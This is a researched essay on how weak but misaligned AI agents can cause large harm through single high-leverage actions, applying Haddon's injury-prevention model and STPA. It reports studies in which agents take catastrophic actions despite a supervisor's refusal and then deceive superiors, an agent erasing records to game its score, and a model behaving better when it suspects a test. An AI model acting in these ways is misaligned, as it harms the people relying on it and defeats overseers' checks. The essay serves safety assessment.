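# How much harm a weak but misaligned AI agent can do through high-leverage actions

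## What the question is, and why weak agents were thought safe

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to complete a task over several steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, sort files, pay invoices and write code, and each of these jobs requires some access to systems that matter to the business. The leading AI companies focus their safety policies on highly capable models, reasoning that serious damage requires great ability. But some actions, called high-leverage actions, have effects far larger than the skill or effort they take. The question is how much harm a weak agent can do through such actions when it pursues something its owners did not want.

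Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its records, and the agent is a poor programmer. Its job includes deleting duplicates, so the company gave it an account that can delete records, but nobody restricted the account to duplicates. The agent can therefore erase the whole archive with one instruction, which requires no programming skill. The outcome depends on how likely the agent is to issue that instruction, whether the system waits for a person to confirm it, and whether a separate copy of the archive exists.

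### The basic terms

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science, the oldest from a 1995 textbook. The definitions differ over how much planning an agent must do, but in all seven the agent acts on its surroundings. It does so through tools, which are pieces of software it can operate, such as a mail program or a database connection. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, use the wider term affordance for any resource or opportunity in the surroundings through which a system can affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to do something through an affordance. In the office case, the link to the records system is an affordance and the right to delete is a permission. If the company kept the link but withdrew the right to delete, the agent could still search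 and file.

Stix and colleagues also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions with good prompting and enough resources, from propensity, which is what it tends to do in real use. One successful trial is enough to show a capability, but measuring a propensity requires observing how often the behavior occurs over many ordinary tasks. A company that has watched its agent behave well for a month has therefore learned something about its propensities but very little about its capabilities.

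A misaligned agent pursues an aim that the people responsible for it did not want, or acts in a way they did not want, whereas a mistaken agent pursues what they wanted but is wrong about the facts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats misalignment and mistakes as separate areas of risk, alongside misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many parties.

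If the office agent erases the archive because someone labelled the folder "duplicates", it has made a mistake that a correct label would have prevented. If the company scores the agent on how few misfiled records remain, and the agent erases the archive because an empty archive contains none, then the agent is misaligned and a correct label would not have stopped it. The company loses the same records in both cases, but preventing the loss takes different measures. Better information and more testing reduce mistakes, but a misaligned agent may also work around a check that would lower its score. An agent can meet the definition of misaligned without malice or human-like intentions.

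### Weakness as a matter of access

For judging harm, it is more useful to define a "weak" agent by the access it can get than by its test scores, its size or its ability to keep a long task on track. An agent can get access in three ways. People can grant it, as the company did when it gave the office agent an account. The agent can find it, for example as a password in a shared document or a key in a file it had to read anyway. Or the agent can create it, by breaking through a security control or deceiving someone into letting it through. A weak agent can use access that it is given or finds, but it cannot reliably create its own.

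This working definition is imprecise. An agent that gets into a badly kept server one time in fifty is weak against most systems but less weak against that one, so weakness depends partly on the defences around the agent. Some grants of access are also larger than they look. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management, which lets it allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Such an agent needs no skill at intrusion, because whoever gave it the account also gave it, in effect, everything the account can be used to reach. Wider access also counts as granted if the agent gets it by asking a busy employee, even if the employee was unwise to agree.

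The level of general ability that counts as weak rises as models improve. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model that could read a screenshot, move a cursor and click, was among the leading models in late 2024, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose it, with its tools, as one of their four worked examples. A model that is weak by the standards of late 2026 would have been a leading one in late 2024. It can do a good deal of ordinary office work competently, which is why a company would give it access.

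### Why weakness looked like safety

Weak agents were thought safe because people don't want to lose their records or money and would stop an agent that tried to destroy either. To do great harm, an agent would have to get past those people, which requires the ability to plan over many steps, hide what it is doing from whoever is watching, and break into systems its owners had closed to it. An agent with none of these abilities would fail early and in plain view, and someone would switch it off.

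The older incident record gives this argument some support. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. The AI itself could be regarded as the malicious party in only two, which involved a video-game opponent that exploited a bug and a set of Wikipedia bots that kept making competing edits. But the count predates current agents, so it is weak evidence about systems that hold real permissions in a company's accounts.

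AI companies use much the same reasoning in their frameworks for deciding when a new model needs extra safeguards. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organisation METR, most of these frameworks define dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows the inference from weakness to safety most clearly. Google assesses a model against a list of capability levels and deems its risk acceptable if it reaches none of them, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the scenarios that the framework covers.

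For misalignment, the lowest level on Google's list combines stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, with situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in. Google describes this as the level above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise". An office agent that can neither hide its actions nor work out where it is running falls below this level, no matter what its account allows it to delete.

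OpenAI's rules are similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the next level, "Critical", as the ability to introduce new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, has three tiers for loss of control, which rise with a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential to take unauthorised action. OpenAI calls most of that scale exploratory. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces California's SB-53, New York's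 RAISE Act and the EU AI Act in part to such frameworks.

These documents address severe harm, and no company claims in them that a weak agent is harmless. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and Google leaves lesser risks to its other safety practices. Stix and colleagues report an apparent expert consensus, as of late 2025, that AI capabilities were insufficient for loss of control, but they use that term only for harm on a national scale or worse and call anything smaller "deviation". A firm could go out of business after losing its archive without the harm coming near any of these thresholds. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from these frameworks that an agent below every threshold is safe to give delete rights.

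The argument from weakness also assumes that great harm takes many steps and that the agent must overcome resistance to get access. Neither assumption holds in the office case. The harm takes one step, so the agent has little to plan and no prolonged activity to conceal, and the company has already given it access.

### Harm as a matter of surroundings

Williams and Yampolskiy take the rival view that anyone assessing an AI has to understand the dangers of the larger system it is part of, and they build a scoring scheme on that basis. One of their examples is a program that exploits a flaw in its simulator. This is an amusing bug in a laboratory, but a similar bug in an autonomous vehicle or an industrial control system would be dangerous, even if the program were no smarter.

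Kasirzadeh and Gabriel show the same dependence in a grid. They grade an agent's efficacy, meaning its power to affect its surroundings, from 0 to 5 based on how much control the agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is. An agent with constrained control over physical things receives a 3, as does an agent with intermediate control in a setting where humans carry out its proposals. The more consequential physical setting makes up for the weaker control, so the same underlying model can have very different profiles in different deployments.

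The authors offer the grades as heuristics, and the office case shows why they should be read that way. Their environments are simulated, mediated by humans, or physical, and a live records system fits none of these categories well. The agent can delete records without going through a person or moving anything physical, and the loss is still real. The authors suggest adding reversibility as a further dimension, which would help a good deal, since the company's main concern after a deletion is whether it can get the records back.

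Stix and colleagues focus on an agent's surroundings for a more practical reason. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, and at what level they become dangerous. An organisation can find out which permissions its agent holds without settling any of these questions. Stix and colleagues therefore propose a framework based on deployment context, affordances and permissions as a complement to work on capabilities.

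People who judge risk by capability have a reasonable reply. A developer will never inspect most of the thousands of settings where its model is used, but it can test the model's abilities before release. A list of permissions is also reliable only if the agent stays within it. A strong agent can create new access for itself, so the assessor can't clearly bound what it might reach and has to measure its ability anyway.

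Both points are good, but they apply mainly to developers and to strong agents. A company deploying a weak agent can examine its own systems, and the agent cannot reliably gain access beyond what it finds there. The environment-first view is therefore most useful for the agents that capability thresholds let through, provided that the company also looks for access it has unintentionally left available.

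AI companies and regulators have begun to consider a system's access and environment as well as its capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now refers to a "capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned systems covers those with both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The entry still makes capability a condition, however, and Anthropic accepts that a developer's early safety case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities and affordances along with capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect, among other things,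 the environments in which its future models operate.

Williams and Yampolskiy open their paper by remarking that, given the technology of 2021, the harm AIs do is "limited to power that we put directly in their control". Both sides of this dispute can use that remark. Those who trust weak agents will emphasize the word "limited" and argue that the agent has only what people hand it, so the real worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Williams and Yampolskiy contrast with narrow AI in their next line. Someone who starts from the agent's surroundings will ask how much power people have handed over, which for the office agent is the entire archive.

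The two readings are compatible, because the sentence sets a limit on the harm without specifying how high that limit is. A weak agent is safe enough only if the limit is low. The word "directly" is less accurate now, because a weak agent can also use access that nobody meant to give it, such as a password it finds in a shared folder. The limit has to account for that kind of access too.

To estimate how much harm an agent could do in a particular deployment, an assessor can borrow from injury prevention, where William Haddon's model explains harm as energy released past barriers that should have contained it. The assessor first looks at the agent's ability and aims, then at everything it can reach, whether that access was granted or accidental. Next, the assessor identifies the actions whose effects are out of proportion to the effort they take, and checks which barriers would hold if the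 agent took one of them. Finally, the assessor estimates how large the loss could be and chooses measures to limit it.

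## The injury-prevention model: energy, barriers and countermeasures

For the first half of the twentieth century, researchers who studied accidents mostly looked for faults in the people who had them. H. W. Heinrich, who wrote on industrial accidents, compared an injury to the last domino in a falling row. As Songer explains in *History of Injury Epidemiology*, the first domino was the worker's ancestry and social environment, which produced a personal fault, such as recklessness or a bad temper. That fault led to an unsafe act, then an accident, then the injury. Car makers and insurers similarly tried to identify the drivers most prone to crashes. People who think weak AI agents are safe also look for the danger in the agent itself.

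### From careless people to energy

Hugh De Haven survived a plane crash in the First World War that killed others, and he wanted to know why he had lived. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He estimated the forces involved and found that the body can survive very large forces if they are spread over more time or a wider area. *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (Haddon, 1980) credits De Haven with showing that most people killed in car crashes would have lived if their cars had packaged them properly. He could show this without knowing whether the drivers had been careless.

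John Gordon, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued in 1949 that injuries follow patterns much as infections do, with seasons, outbreaks and differences between town and country. *From monocausality to systems thinking* recounts one of his comparisons, between a typhoid outbreak in a circus troupe and a nightclub fire. Cases in both were sharply concentrated at the start. But Gordon misidentified the cause of injuries. Epidemiologists use "agent" for the thing in the environment without which a particular kind of damage cannot occur, such as the microbe in an infection. Gordon applied the term to objects like a loose floorboard or a glass door. Haddon objected that people get hurt without floorboards or glass doors, so neither can be the necessary cause.

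James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, wrote in 1961 that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." He sorted the energy into mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical forms. William Haddon, a physician who later became the first head of the US federal highway safety agency, reached nearly the same view three months later without having read Gibson's paper. Haddon added the idea of a carrier that transmits the energy. A power line carries electricity and a moving car carries mechanical energy, just as a mosquito carries malaria. It is often easier to control the carrier than what it carries.

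### Energy and what a body can bear

*Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) describes Haddon's central idea that injury occurs when energy reaches a body in amounts, or at rates, that that particular body cannot withstand. Haddon also included injuries caused by a lack of something, such as drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning, which interfere with the body's own use of energy, and frostbite, which results from a lack of heat.

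A moving car shows how the quantities work. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A car going 60 km/h instead of 50 is 20% faster but carries 44% more kinetic energy, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. For a 1,500 kg car, the energy rises from about 145,000 joules to about 208,000. A good driver is less likely to crash than a bad one, but if both hit the same wall at 60 km/h in the same car, the crashes dissipate the same energy, because kinetic energy depends only on mass and speed.

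The rate at which energy reaches the body matters as much as the amount. The average force on a body as it stops equals its kinetic energy divided by its stopping distance. Someone travelling at 50 km/h who hits a hard dashboard and stops within 5 centimetres decelerates at an average of nearly 200 times gravity. If a belt and a crumpling car stretch the stop to half a metre, the average drops to about 20 times gravity. Baker and Haddon report in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974) that John Stapp, who tested harnesses on himself for the US Air Force, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. That is also an average of about 20 times gravity.

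Energy can also stay stored until someone disturbs it. *Occupational Injuries and Workplace Violence* (Castillo, Pizatella and colleagues, 2025) describes a forklift operator in Oregon who unknowingly destabilised a stack of pallets. A loaded pallet weighing about 2,000 pounds fell from about 20 feet and killed him. It held roughly 54,000 joules of potential energy before he touched the stack, and one wrong move with the forklift released it. The pallet's weight and height determined how severe the accident was, and dislodging it took very little skill.

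### Ten strategies and a matrix

Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, developed a list that he had first published in 1970 under the title *On the Escape of Tigers*. By 1980 he had reworded it to cover hazards of every kind. The later version runs as follows, with some of his own examples:

1. Prevent the creation of the hazard (produce no plutonium).
2. Reduce the amount of it (lower vehicle speeds, put less lead in paint).
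3. Prevent its release (timber the roof of a mine).
4. Change the rate or the spread of the release (brakes, shutoff valves).
5. Separate the hazard from what it could damage, in time or space (evacuation, walkways over a danger).
6. Put a material barrier between the two (surgeon's gloves, childproof caps).
7. Change the relevant qualities of the hazard (roadside poles that break away).
8. Make what needs protection more resistant (immunization, earthquake-resistant buildings).
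9. Begin to counter damage already done (rescue the shipwrecked).
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate (rebuild after a fire).

Haddon presented the list as an aid to thought and warned that it was not a formula for particular cases. His one firm preference was for "passive" measures, which work without the cooperation of the person at risk. An example is purifying the public water supply instead of telling people to boil their water.

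The early history of the seat belt, which unlike an airbag protects only people who put it on, supports him. Baker and Haddon describe a trial in a community with two television cables, where viewers on one cable saw a well-made campaign for seat belts and then wore them no more than before. Warning lights and buzzers in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had handled their belts in the right order, which raised use from about a quarter of drivers to about half.

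Baker and Haddon also argued that a countermeasure need not address what started the accident. A guardrail can save lives when the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, when the brakes fail, or when the road is icy. The suicidal driver most resembles a misaligned agent, because that driver wants to crash. A guardrail can still stop the car, even if nobody knew the driver was suicidal.

Haddon's matrix arranges the same opportunities by time and place. Suppose a driver who has been drinking enters a wet bend too fast at night, leaves the road and hits a signpost. The table lists some of the factors that determine how badly the driver is hurt.

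| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the crash** | How much the driver drank, and the choice of speed | Condition of tyres and brakes | Lighting, road surface, warning of the bend |
| **During the crash** | Whether the driver wears a belt, and how much force the driver's body can take | Airbag, and a steering column that cushions the chest | A guardrail, or a signpost that gives way |
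| **After the crash** | The driver's general health | Whether the doors open and the fuel stays in the tank | Speed of the ambulance, skill of the trauma team |

Blaming a crash on the driver's drinking covers only one of the matrix's nine cells. The matrix also shows when each measure has to be ready. A car crash does its damage in well under a tenth of a second, so the measures in the middle row, which covers the crash itself, have to be in place beforehand.

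US vehicle standards that grew out of this approach saved an estimated 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002, according to Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety*. That figure can't be exact, because it depends on how many people would have died without the standards. But Songer reports a clear decline in US road deaths, from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, though better roads and medical care also contributed.

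### The same model for an AI agent

The parts of the injury model have rough counterparts in the case of the office agent and the archive.

| Injury model | Car crash | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, or stored hazard | Motion of the car | Irreplaceable records that one instruction can erase |
| Carrier | The car | The account with the right to delete |
| Whoever sets it off | The driver | The AI agent |
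| Release | The collision | The system carries out the deletion |
| Barrier | Guardrail, belt, airbag | A person who must confirm, or a limit on how much the account can delete |
| What suffers the damage | The people in the car | The company, and the people whose records it keeps |
| Threshold | The force a body can take | The loss the company can absorb and still operate |

In epidemiology, an agent is the necessary cause of an injury, and an AI agent is not an agent in that sense. A clerk or a faulty script could erase the archive from the same account, so the AI is not the necessary cause of the loss, just as the floorboard was not in Gordon's example. The loss requires records that matter, working permission to erase them, and the lack of a usable second copy. An assessor who studies only the AI model will miss all three. The model still matters because it affects how likely the release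 is, as a driver's drinking affects how likely a crash is.

The preference for passive protection applies well to AI agents. Telling the agent never to delete originals is active protection, because it works only if the agent complies. Removing the account's permission to delete them is passive, and works whatever the agent is trying to do. The difference matters more for a misaligned agent than it did for drivers, because most drivers wanted to survive and so had a reason to comply.

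The model is harder to apply to the archive, which is both the hazard and what needs protection. In a crash these are separate, because the energy is in the car and the damage is to a person. With the archive, the potential for damage comes from the combination of valuable records and an account that can destroy them. A "stored hazard" therefore depends partly on permissions, and a company can create one by changing a setting, without adding any records.

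### Where the analogy fails

Because energy is conserved, a car can deliver no more energy in a collision than its kinetic energy, ½mv², plus whatever its burning fuel releases. An engineer can calculate both before a crash. Data has no such limit, because a program can copy a customer list a thousand times without using up the original, and every copy can do harm. Copying can also help the company, since with a good backup of the archive, a deletion that would have been ruinous may only disrupt work for a day. But a backup doesn't help the customers if the agent has sent their details to a stranger.

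Money looks more like energy, because a payment only moves it from one account to another. But if the agent can borrow or sign contracts in the company's name, the company can lose more than its starting balance. There is also no physical constant that converts records or payments into harm. Disclosing a list of names may be harmless if it comes from a bakery but dangerous if it comes from a clinic. An assessor has to estimate the harm case by case, and will be less sure of the estimate than an engineer is of a car's weight.

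Some hazards don't exist until the agent creates them, for example by giving customers bad advice or writing faulty code into a product. Haddon's first two strategies cover the creation of hazards, but an inventory of what the company already holds would miss these cases. This is a smaller problem for weak agents than for strong ones, because creating a serious new hazard usually takes skill. But giving bad advice takes no skill, and a weak agent can repeat it to ten thousand customers.

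The most serious difference between an AI agent and a physical hazard is that the agent may search for gaps in the barriers. Highway engineers can judge a guardrail by how often cars go through it, because most drivers who leave the road did not choose the spot. If a check blocks something a misaligned agent is pursuing, the agent may try other routes and find an unprotected one. Even a long record of stopping honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a barrier would stop such an agent.

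Injury researchers had already seen a mild form of this with seat-belt buzzers. Most drivers who wanted to drive without a belt got around the buzzer, though they weren't attacking anything. Haddon's title was about tigers, which do test their cages, and by 1980 Haddon claimed that his strategies covered weapons and even governments that wage war. That claim seems right. Separation, for example, protects against a tiger as well as against a brick. But when the hazard can look for a way around a barrier, an assessor can't predict the barrier's performance from its past failure rate.

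People also change their behavior in response to a barrier. *Safety at the edge* (Ryerson, Long and colleagues, 2020) reports that cars with anti-lock brakes, which should have made them safer, were 24% more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants. Some drivers did not know how to use the brakes, and others who knew them well drove in more dangerous conditions because they had them. A company similarly takes on more risk when it adds a confirmation step and then gives its agent wider permissions because the step feels safe.

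### The objection from systems theory

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to this way of thinking. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents in complex systems often come from inadequate control over how the parts interact, rather than from a chain of failures in which one barrier after another gives way. Every part may be working as its designers specified. A well-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, its sensors correctly detected the jolt of the legs unfolding, and its software, working as written, treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

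Baker and Haddon called airbags extremely reliable, based on field tests. But the designers had assumed that every passenger would sit upright and be the size of an adult man, as Ryerson and colleagues recount, and airbags that inflated as intended killed children and shorter women in the front seat.

Leveson treats a system as a set of controllers, human or software, that act on a process and get feedback about its state. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses people want to avoid and maps who controls what. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe for the controller to take it, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. The analyst then works out what could lead the controller to behave in one of these unsafe ways, which is often missing or misleading feedback.

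Applying STPA to the office case can reveal problems that an assessor would miss by only listing barriers. Suppose the company does keep a second copy of the archive, and a program updates the copy every night to match the original. If the agent erases the archive in the afternoon, the program erases the copy at midnight. An assessor who counted the copy as protection would be wrong, even though no component failed.

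Both readings also fit the forklift accident. The energy model focuses on the ton of soft drinks 20 feet up. Castillo and colleagues also list the absence of routine inspections, training that left out the risk of unstable stacks, and poor visual cues about which side to load from. The operator was working about 70 hours a week across two jobs, and his employer did not treat fatigue as a hazard. Leveson would probably start with these factors, since most concern supervision and feedback.

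Researchers have begun to use her approach on AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published safety argument for an AI agent that its developer could not simply trust. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions and traced how some of them could arise. He concluded from this single case that the method finds causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and he recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and model testing, not in place of them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi et al., 2026) addresses more ordinary harms, such as an agent leaking private data or overwriting important records. It proposes using STPA to find the hazards in an agent's workflow, then turning the results into software-enforced rules about where data may go and in what order the agent may use its tools.

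This work makes it hard to defend the energy model as a complete account of accidents. Ryerson and colleagues, writing about automated vehicles, keep Haddon's matrix but combine it with the Swiss cheese model, in which harm gets through when the holes in successive barriers line up. They want several parties to share responsibility for each stage of a crash, which partly addresses Leveson's concern with who controls what.

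One advantage the energy model still has for someone judging a weak agent is that it works without a theory of why things go wrong. Haddon pointed out that pasteurization protects people even when nobody knows which germs are in the milk. An assessor can likewise protect an archive without knowing what the agent is pursuing. STPA does not require knowing the agent's motives either, but it does require a map of the controllers and their feedback, which many companies do not have.

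The energy model's other advantage is that it starts with the size of the possible harm. Leveson's STPA method can identify dozens of ways control might fail, but it does not separate those that would waste an hour's work from those that would close the business. Asking how much damage could be released gives the assessor a reason to examine the archive before the meeting-room calendar. A company with one agent and one archive will learn most of what it needs this way. STPA is worth the extra work once several programs or people can act on the same records.

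## Judging the agent: how much its ability and its aims matter

An assessor who starts from the size of the possible harm still has to assess the agent. The agent's ability determines whether it can reach hazards that nobody gave it access to. Its propensity affects how likely it is to release a hazard it can already reach. The assessor also needs to know how consistently the agent behaves when given the same task, because an erratic agent takes many more trials to judge.

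Ability is the easiest of the three to test. Arguments for trusting weak agents often rely on a guess about propensity, that a model too limited to plan or deceive is also too limited to have dangerous aims.

### Whether bad aims require ability

An agent's bad aim can come entirely from the people who set its task. The office agent that empties the archive to lower its count of misfiled records is doing what its score rewards. A program far simpler than any AI model could do the same.

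Models can also pick up harmful tendencies that nobody meant to give them. Companies often train a model a little further to suit it to a particular job. In 2025 researchers found that training a model this way on one narrow task can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Researchers disagree about whether small models are prone to it.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in OpenAI's models. After the extra training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, up from 0%. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, and weaker models showed almost no effect. But the paper also reports that another group found the effect in chat models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers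 that make up a model. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, has 671 billion. The highest rate that group found was 40%. The rate rose with size in two of the three model families, so the smallest models in those families presumably scored well below 40%.

In the supplement to the same paper, the researchers say the best current explanation for this is that a model infers a malicious intention behind its training examples and then carries it over to other subjects. They regard that as fairly advanced reasoning, so they conclude that weaker models show the effect very slightly if at all.

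Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found an even sharper divide. They put 12 open models through the same narrow training twice. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others, including one with about 30 billion parameters, became misaligned in one of the two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite 2025 results from a single model family, in which the misalignment rate was about 42% at 32 billion parameters and between 0 and 9% at 8 billion.

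A later comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), does not show this pattern. The researchers tested eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters for changes in eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and dangerous advice. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A 14-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 0.57, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.31. Two models from one family both scored about 0.22, although one was three times the size of the other. In another family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter one. But the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The 14-billion-parameter model also became less capable, which may account for part of its score.

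The studies used different training material and different questions, and both affect the results considerably. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the 20% figure for GPT-4o came from eight questions that the original researchers had picked because they produced interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model but found that its onset and reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the training data, such as answer length.

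On balance, small models seem less prone to emergent misalignment, but no study has found a size below which a model is reliably free of it. All these rates come from answers to questions, and Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. An agent that says alarming things in a test might still file records properly. The most useful lesson for an assessor is to check whether anyone has trained the model further since its developer tested it, because the developer's results would then describe a different model.

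### Steady wrong goals and scattered failures

An agent with a harmful tendency may act on it every time or only now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which is more typical of AI failures. The classic worry is an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal. The alternative is that it fails as a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal at all. To tell these apart, they usually ran a model at least 30 times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

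error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake.

Suppose two office agents should never delete an original record. The first deletes 10 originals on every run, so its bias is 10 and its variance and incoherence are both 0. The second deletes none on nine runs and 100 on the tenth. Its average is also 10, so its squared bias is 100, but its variance is 900 and its incoherence is 0.9. A single test would expose the first agent's fault, but a company could easily miss the second's, which does ten times as much damage when it appears.

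Hägele and colleagues tested several leading models of 2025, and a family of smaller open ones, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Models failed less coherently when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models failed more coherently than small ones on easy questions but tended to fail less coherently on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

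They conclude that failures of advanced AI systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal. This is reassuring about elaborate schemes, since a plan that needs fifty steps in the right order will probably collapse if the agent keeps changing course. It is much less reassuring about high-leverage actions, because erasing the archive takes only one step, and an agent can take that step even during a run that is incoherent as a whole.

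Scattered errors are also harder to correct in an agent than in a chatbot. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers over several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An office can similarly compare ten drafts of a letter and keep the best. But as the researchers note, an agent usually can't reset the world and try again, so repeated attempts wouldn't help once it had deleted the office's archive.

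Their result applies to tasks with a clear right answer, where they believe training had rewarded the models for roughly the right thing. Where people reward the wrong thing, they expect steady errors to dominate as models improve. The office agent scored on misfiled records is an example, and a better model would probably empty the archive more consistently. An assessor should therefore examine how the company scores the agent as well as how the agent behaves. Fixing the scoring may remove steady errors, but scattered errors will remain until something limits what a single action can do.

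### Whether better reasoning makes an agent safer

If weak agents can have bad aims, and can do damage without any steady aim, a company might hope that a more able model would make better choices. *Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14,400 simulations of 12 models, all from early 2025 or before.

Each model played an agent on a mission in a war or a biology laboratory. In half the scenarios the agent was trying to gain something, such as a scientific award, and in the other half it was trying to prevent a disaster, such as an invasion. On each turn it chose from a fixed list of actions, exactly one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike in the war scenarios. The agent could ask a supervisor for permission to take that action, but the supervisor always refused. A second AI model described the result of each turn, and the researchers gave every action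 a 75% chance of a bad outcome, which kept the agent under pressure. The simulation ended when the agent took the catastrophic action or after 30 turns.

They ran this 100 times for each model in each of four scenarios, which makes 4,800 simulations. The other 9,600 followed up on cases where the agent had taken the catastrophic action without asking. A superior asked what had happened, and the agent could admit it, deny it, give a vague answer or blame someone else.

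Most of the models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13% to 99%. One exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which consistently refused in the war scenarios. Xu and colleagues compared these rates with each model's score on a public test of reasoning. Among the eight ordinary models, better reasoners took the catastrophic action less often. The other four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they had the highest scores but took the catastrophic action unusually often. Better reasoners were also more likely to go ahead after the supervisor had refused and to deceive the superior afterwards.

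Xu and colleagues summarise their results as showing that stronger reasoning often increases the risk. Their data support a narrower claim, since risk fell as reasoning improved among two thirds of the models, and the evidence for an increase comes from only four, three of them from OpenAI. How developers trained those four may explain the increase better than their reasoning ability does. Still, the results undermine the hope that a company can make an agent safe simply by buying a cleverer model.

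The stakes were also imaginary, and the set-up pushed the agents towards the catastrophic action. That action was always an option, the news was mostly bad, and the agent at first had no way to withdraw. When Xu and colleagues let GPT-4o abandon the mission, it took the catastrophic action much less often, though still frequently. A model may also treat a written war game as fiction. Xu and colleagues say that their conclusions may not carry over directly to real deployments, and the percentages don't predict what an office agent would do.

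Other results in the study depend less on how realistic the story is. GPT-4o took the catastrophic action less often when the researchers described its consequences as worse, and more often when they described it as more effective. When the instructions required GPT-4o to get permission first, it broke the rule or defied the supervisor's answer at most eight times in 1,000 simulations of each scenario. That is a large improvement, but eight in a thousand is still too many for an action that could close a business.

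Every model chose from the same list of actions, so the weakest could launch the same strike as the strongest. Ability changed the odds that an agent would take the catastrophic action, but not how much damage that action could do.

### What a clean test result is worth

Developers test a model's propensity to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation and watching what it does. A good result can be misleading, as it was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A company might well choose this small, fast model for routine office work.

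Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 in invented scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. According to the model's *System Card* (2025), it behaved almost perfectly, and its handful of bad responses may have come from misreading the scenario. But in all three scenarios the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic judged that this had "largely invalidated" the scenarios and withheld the full results. In Anthropic's main automated tests, the model voiced such suspicions in about 9% of 830 conversations, even after Anthropic had filtered out less realistic scenarios.

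A model may behave better when a task looks like a test than it would at work, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how it would respond to real temptations. Anthropic notes that a bad score would have been more informative, because it would have been a cause for concern even if the model had recognised the test. These tests can therefore reveal a harmful propensity but can't rule one out.

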